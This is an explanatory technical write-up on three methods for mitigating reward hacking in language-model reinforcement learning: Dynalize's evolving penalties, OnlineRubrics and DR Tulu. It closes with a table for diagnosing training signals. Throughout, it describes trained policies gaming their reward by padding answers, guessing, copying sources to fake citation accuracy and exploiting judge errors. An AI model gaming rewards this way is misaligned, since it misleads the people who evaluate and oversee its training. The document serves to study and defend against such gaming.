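Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add penalties to an ordinary preference-trained reward model. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

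1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, two to each of 16 prompts. It sees their reward-model scores and whether each score is above or below the average for its prompt.
2. It looks for faults in the higher-scoring answers and describes each as a penalty that a judge can check on a single answer. It must find the fault in answers to at least two prompts.
3. A second check discards any penalty that repeats an existing one. At most one new penalty takes effect each time.
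4. A smaller judge checks every training answer against all active penalties.
5. If none of the sampled answers triggers a penalty any longer, the method retires it.

The policy then trains on this reward:

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The researchers tested the method on counselling replies and short stories, training a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps. On a counselling benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. On a writing benchmark scored out of 100, the score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 without penalties and from 62.1 to 60.5 with them. The penalties reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The model that wrote the penalties also judged both benchmarks, but two other judges found that the penalties gave a similar or larger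 advantage on the counselling conversations.

Many of the penalties targeted padding. The counselling penalties covered asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length and giving overlong lists of instructions. In the writing run, the method added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and reintroduced it at step 45, so a fault can return after its penalty is removed.

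Retraining the reward model did not remove the need to watch the training run and judge the trained model. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to train it to prefer answers without the faults they had found. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at about 78.5 per cent, and a new policy learned to exploit it in mostly different ways.

The judge is the main running cost because it checks 512 answers per step, or about 102,000 over the whole run. The larger model reads samples only about 40 times, in the background.

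### Several penalties for one fault

The reward formula counts penalties, so two that describe the same fault deduct a full point for it. The prompt for the duplicate check warns about this and asks for strictness, yet the accepted counselling penalties still include five about explaining why an exercise works:

- unwarranted scientific explanation
- an over-elaborate rationale for a tool
- an unprompted mini-lecture
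- over-explaining a technique
- a lecture before a proposal

If all five penalties were active at once, a reply with one explanatory passage could lose 2.5 points, while the average reward-model score late in the run was only about 1. The policy might then stop explaining exercises even to patients who would benefit. The five may never have been active together, because the method retires unused penalties. The paper doesn't measure the effect of overlap.

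A builder can check for this by counting how often each pair of penalties applies to the same answer. If two nearly always occur together, the builder can merge them or cap their combined deduction at 0.5 points. Having a person read answers that lose more than a point also helps, since one of the penalties may be lowering the score for something useful.

### OnlineRubrics

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written rubric and extends it at every training step. For each question, a language model compares eight pairs of answers. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the starting model or the policy of the previous step. The language model turns differences the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. A second prompt merges overlapping criteria, leaving about eight, which count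 towards the reward for that step alongside the original rubric.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,500 everyday questions with human-written rubrics, then tested it on AlpacaEval:

| Reward | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Fixed rubrics plus general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
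| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Fixed rubrics raised the plain win rate by 16 points but did not improve the length-controlled rate, so the gain may have come mostly from longer answers. OnlineRubrics improved both, though it raised the length-controlled rate by only two or three points. The general criteria, which are the same for every question and need no new comparisons, achieved nearly the same length-controlled rate as OnlineRubrics. OnlineRubrics had a clearer lead on Arena-Hard, scoring up to 56.5 per cent against 53.8 for the general criteria.

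New criteria can themselves encourage padding. For a question about synthesizing a chemical, Rezaei and colleagues list 13 new criteria with a total weight of 43. One, with a weight of 3, rewards a concise answer. Most of the others reward adding material, such as purification steps, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. This may help explain why OnlineRubrics did little to prevent padding in Ryu and colleagues' comparison with FORK.

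Three passes through 1,500 questions require 36,000 pairwise comparisons, plus 4,500 merging steps. The judge also has to mark each answer on about 18 criteria instead of 10.

### DR Tulu

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses search results to write grading criteria for each question, and these stay in use throughout. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the sampled answers and what the model found in its searches, then adds two kinds of criteria. Positive ones reward useful information that the rubric lacks, and negative ones penalize faults such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate.

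To keep the list short, the system removes any added criterion on which all answers to a question score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps those at the top. For a yes-or-no criterion met by a share p of the answers, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 when half the answers meet it and 0.22 when 95 per cent do. Criteria that divide the answers give GRPO the most to learn from. But if every answer is padded, they all score the same on a criterion against padding, so the system removes it. A builder can guard against this by archiving removed criteria and checking answers against them at each checkpoint.

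The average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. Removing the evolving criteria lowered the average on three of the benchmarks by at most 2 points, so they account for only a small part of the gain. The difference did widen as training continued. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini applied them, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model the policy was trained from, did both.

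The final run took 27,000 GPU hours, but that figure covers all of the training. At each step, the evolving criteria add one call per question to the criteria writer, whose long input contains every sampled answer and its search history.

Shao and colleagues report that some benchmark scores that looked flat rose after much longer training, so a plateau alone is a weak reason to stop. They also report that the runs with the highest training reward were not always the best on outside tests. If a method changes the reward during training, a reward of 0.60 may measure something different at step 500 than at step 100, so a builder should also score every checkpoint with one fixed rubric.

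### Reading the signals together

The table gives the most likely cause of each pattern. Before acting on it, someone should read about 30 answers from the current checkpoint alongside the starting model's answers to the same questions. "Blind judges" are judges who don't see the rubric.

| Training reward | Stronger grader's reward | Other signals | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
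| Rises | Rises | Answers grow longer, the share of wrong claims is steady, and blind judges prefer the starting model | Padding | Return to the last checkpoint that blind judges preferred to the starting model. Correct a reward model for length, or add a precision measure to a rubric. |
| Rises | Rises if it uses the same acceptance rule | Answers contain more guesses or claims, a larger share are wrong, and first-guess accuracy is flat | Guessing | Reject lists or charge for each wrong item, then restart from a checkpoint before the increase. |
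| Rises | Levels off or falls | The exploitation rate and the weight of wrong credits both rise | Judge error | Return to the stronger grader's peak. Split compound criteria or change the judge, and test it again before resuming. |
| Rises | Rises | Length and errors are steady, but blind judges prefer the starting model | A fault that the rubric omits, such as repeated phrasing | Read the comparisons that the policy lost and add one penalty for the fault. |
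| Rises | Rises | Blind judges prefer the trained model, and the share of wrong claims is steady or falling | Real improvement | Continue, and keep reading a sample of answers. |
| Flat | Flat | No other measurement changes | Slow learning, or little left to learn | Continue if the budget allows, and stop if blind judges begin to prefer the starting model. |
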